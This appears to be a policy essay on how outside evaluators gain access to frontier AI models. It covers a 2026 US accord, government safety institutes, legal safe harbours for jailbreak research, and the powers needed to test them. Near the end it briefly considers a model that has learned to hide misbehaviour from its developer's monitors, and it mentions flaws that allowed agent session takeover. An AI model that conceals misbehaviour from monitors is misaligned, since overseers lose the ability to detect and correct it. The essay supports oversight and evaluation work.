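On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order inviting AI companies to submit their most powerful models for government review up to 30 days before release, though companies can offer less time or none. According to PPC Land, his administration had revoked a Biden-era requirement in January 2025. Thirty calendar days include about 21 business days, so a company that gave the full 30 days would just meet the 20 business days that AEF-1 treats as a common minimum.

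The government has not published the rules of its voluntary framework. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (2026) described a White House meeting in August with the largest companies and the frustration of smaller ones. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published list of hacking tests would help developers train their models for them. But the public needs to know who runs the model, whether the safeguards are on and who can stop a release, and publishing these details would not reveal any test questions.

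The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it with Trump, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It asks each company to set up four layers of control:

- Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release.
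- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing.
- An independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The third commitment calls for a better assessment than the Illinois law does. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the wording, which has an outsider assess whether controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". An evaluator could hardly do that properly from documents alone, yet the commitment does not give evaluators a right to run anything. "Independent" could also describe either METR or a consulting firm with a large contract from the company being assessed.

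Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or set a single method of testing. The companies will meet to develop standards themselves. The four commitments call for the outside evaluator's findings to go to a board committee and do not mention the public. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirement. A company that falsely claimed to have had an independent audit might face a case for deceiving consumers, but that would not give any evaluator access to the model.

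The accord has had some effect, since OpenAI cited it when announcing its embedded evaluators in November. The accord also states that it may make sense to turn its commitments into law. The FRONTIER Act is still a bill in Congress, so it gives evaluators no legal rights. Illinois lets developers comply with an equivalent federal standard instead of the state's, but that standard must require independent audits at least as strict, so a voluntary accord would not qualify.

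### Government institutes as evaluators

Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart get access to closed models by asking for it, so what they may change varies from one agreement to the next. In September 2025, OpenAI described giving the British institute helpful-only models, internal details of its safeguards and the reasoning of its safety monitor. It also described turning off some protections so that the institute could study the others separately. The institute's testers sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. The American center, then called CAISI, found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that together could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

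Few private evaluators had that much access at the time. Good relations probably made it possible, since a company is more willing to reveal its safeguards to testers who will help fix them and keep quiet in the meantime. But an institute that relies on good relations has a reason to protect them, and it cannot insist on seeing the final version, as the British institute found with GPT-5.5.

Both institutes recruit from AI companies. Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, came from OpenAI, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from Google DeepMind. Companies can also pay the institute's staff much more than the government does, so although these public employees don't need to win the next contract, they may still hope for a company job.

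Governments also want investment and other help from the companies they test, which gives ministers a reason to dislike reports that embarrass those companies. In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and, on the same day, announced a partnership with Anthropic on using AI in public services. The two decisions may be unrelated, and the institute has continued to publish awkward findings about Anthropic's models.

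Political direction is more visible in the United States. The Commerce Department reorganised CAISI in June 2025 and gave it two jobs: testing models and guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. An evaluator with both jobs might hesitate to publish a finding that a foreign regulator could use. In September 2025, CAISI published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the Commerce Secretary said the evaluation showed that American AI was dominant.

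The DeepSeek results may well be accurate. Because the weights were public, CAISI could run the models on its own computers without asking the company, and other researchers could repeat the tests. The same is not true of closed American models, and CAISI has since stopped publishing its research. An institute that publishes its criticism of foreign models but not its findings on domestic ones will give readers a misleading comparison, even if every test is sound.

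### Testing without an invitation

Anyone with an account can test a released model, but the company's terms of service may forbid the most useful tests. OpenAI's terms, for instance, prohibit users from bypassing its protective measures, which a researcher looking for jailbreaks has to do. The company can close the researcher's account, and in the United States it could also threaten to sue under laws against computer hacking or breaking digital locks.

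In late 2023 and early 2024, the artist Reid Southen showed that the image generator Midjourney would produce near-copies of scenes from well-known films. The company banned him, and he had to open new accounts to continue. A ban might not stop a researcher at a large university, but a freelancer who pays for their own access may decide not to risk another test.

In March 2024, Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed a legal and a technical safe harbour in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. The legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow reasonable rules for disclosing what they find. The technical safe harbour protects these testers' accounts. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

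The technical part is harder, because a company cannot easily tell a researcher from a criminal when both ask a model about nerve agents. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other trusted organisations could approve researchers in advance, so that the company would not choose its own critics. Alternatively, companies could keep banning suspicious accounts but offer a quick and transparent appeal. Neither option would protect someone who caused real harm while claiming to do research.

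Some companies had already promised not to sue security researchers, but several, including Meta and Anthropic, reserved sole discretion to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Researchers therefore could not know whether the promise applied to them until the company had seen their findings.

The biggest advance since then is in the EU's Code of Practice. After release, signatories give some outside evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. The exception for similarly safe models applies to this access too. Signatories also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's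 disclosure procedure, which normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days.

This promise protects publication more firmly than OpenAI's agreement with Transluce, which indefinitely bars publishing results about internal models. But it covers evaluators whom the developer has accepted under its own published criteria. It does not clearly protect strangers with ordinary accounts, the people Longpre and colleagues most wanted to help. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for finding security flaws, published a standard safe-harbour statement for AI research. The statement would protect strangers, but only where a company chooses to adopt it.

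American law has changed less. The Justice Department has said since 2022 that it will not prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but companies can still sue, and research on bias or deception may not count as security research. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI researchers from the law on digital locks, partly because it thought other obstacles, such as the companies' own terms, hindered researchers more.

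### Which powers would settle a hard question

To check whether a model has learned to hide misbehaviour from its developer's monitors, an evaluator would need to run several checkpoints of the model, read its training records and attack the monitors.

The European Commission could order much of this for a model on the EU market and bring in experts it chose. An auditor in Illinois could find that the company had skipped a review its framework required, but would have no right to test the monitors. A Californian auditor could do only what its client had agreed to. The British institute could ask for access and might well get it. METR's team at Anthropic could probably start immediately, because it already has most of the access it needs.

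The deepest access in use today has the weakest legal basis, and the law with the strongest powers is only a few months old. Giving up the voluntary work while the law matures would be a mistake, since METR and the British institute are learning what evaluators need to ask for, but it would be worse to assume that developers will keep offering this access after a finding stops a launch.

Licensing private auditors adds people and professional rules, which public bodies badly need, but a licence does not give auditors access to a developer's systems. The most promising approach is for a public body with the power to demand access to use it on behalf of private experts it selects and pays. Article 92 already allows this. Illinois could move towards it by letting the state assign auditors from a list, perhaps one based on California's criteria, and by adding an explicit right to run the model.

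Such a system would depend heavily on the public body, because officials who want to promote their country's AI industry could assign lenient auditors or never open an investigation. Publishing each appointment, the reasons for it and a redacted version of every report would make such favoritism easier to notice. The Commission could start publishing these without a new law.
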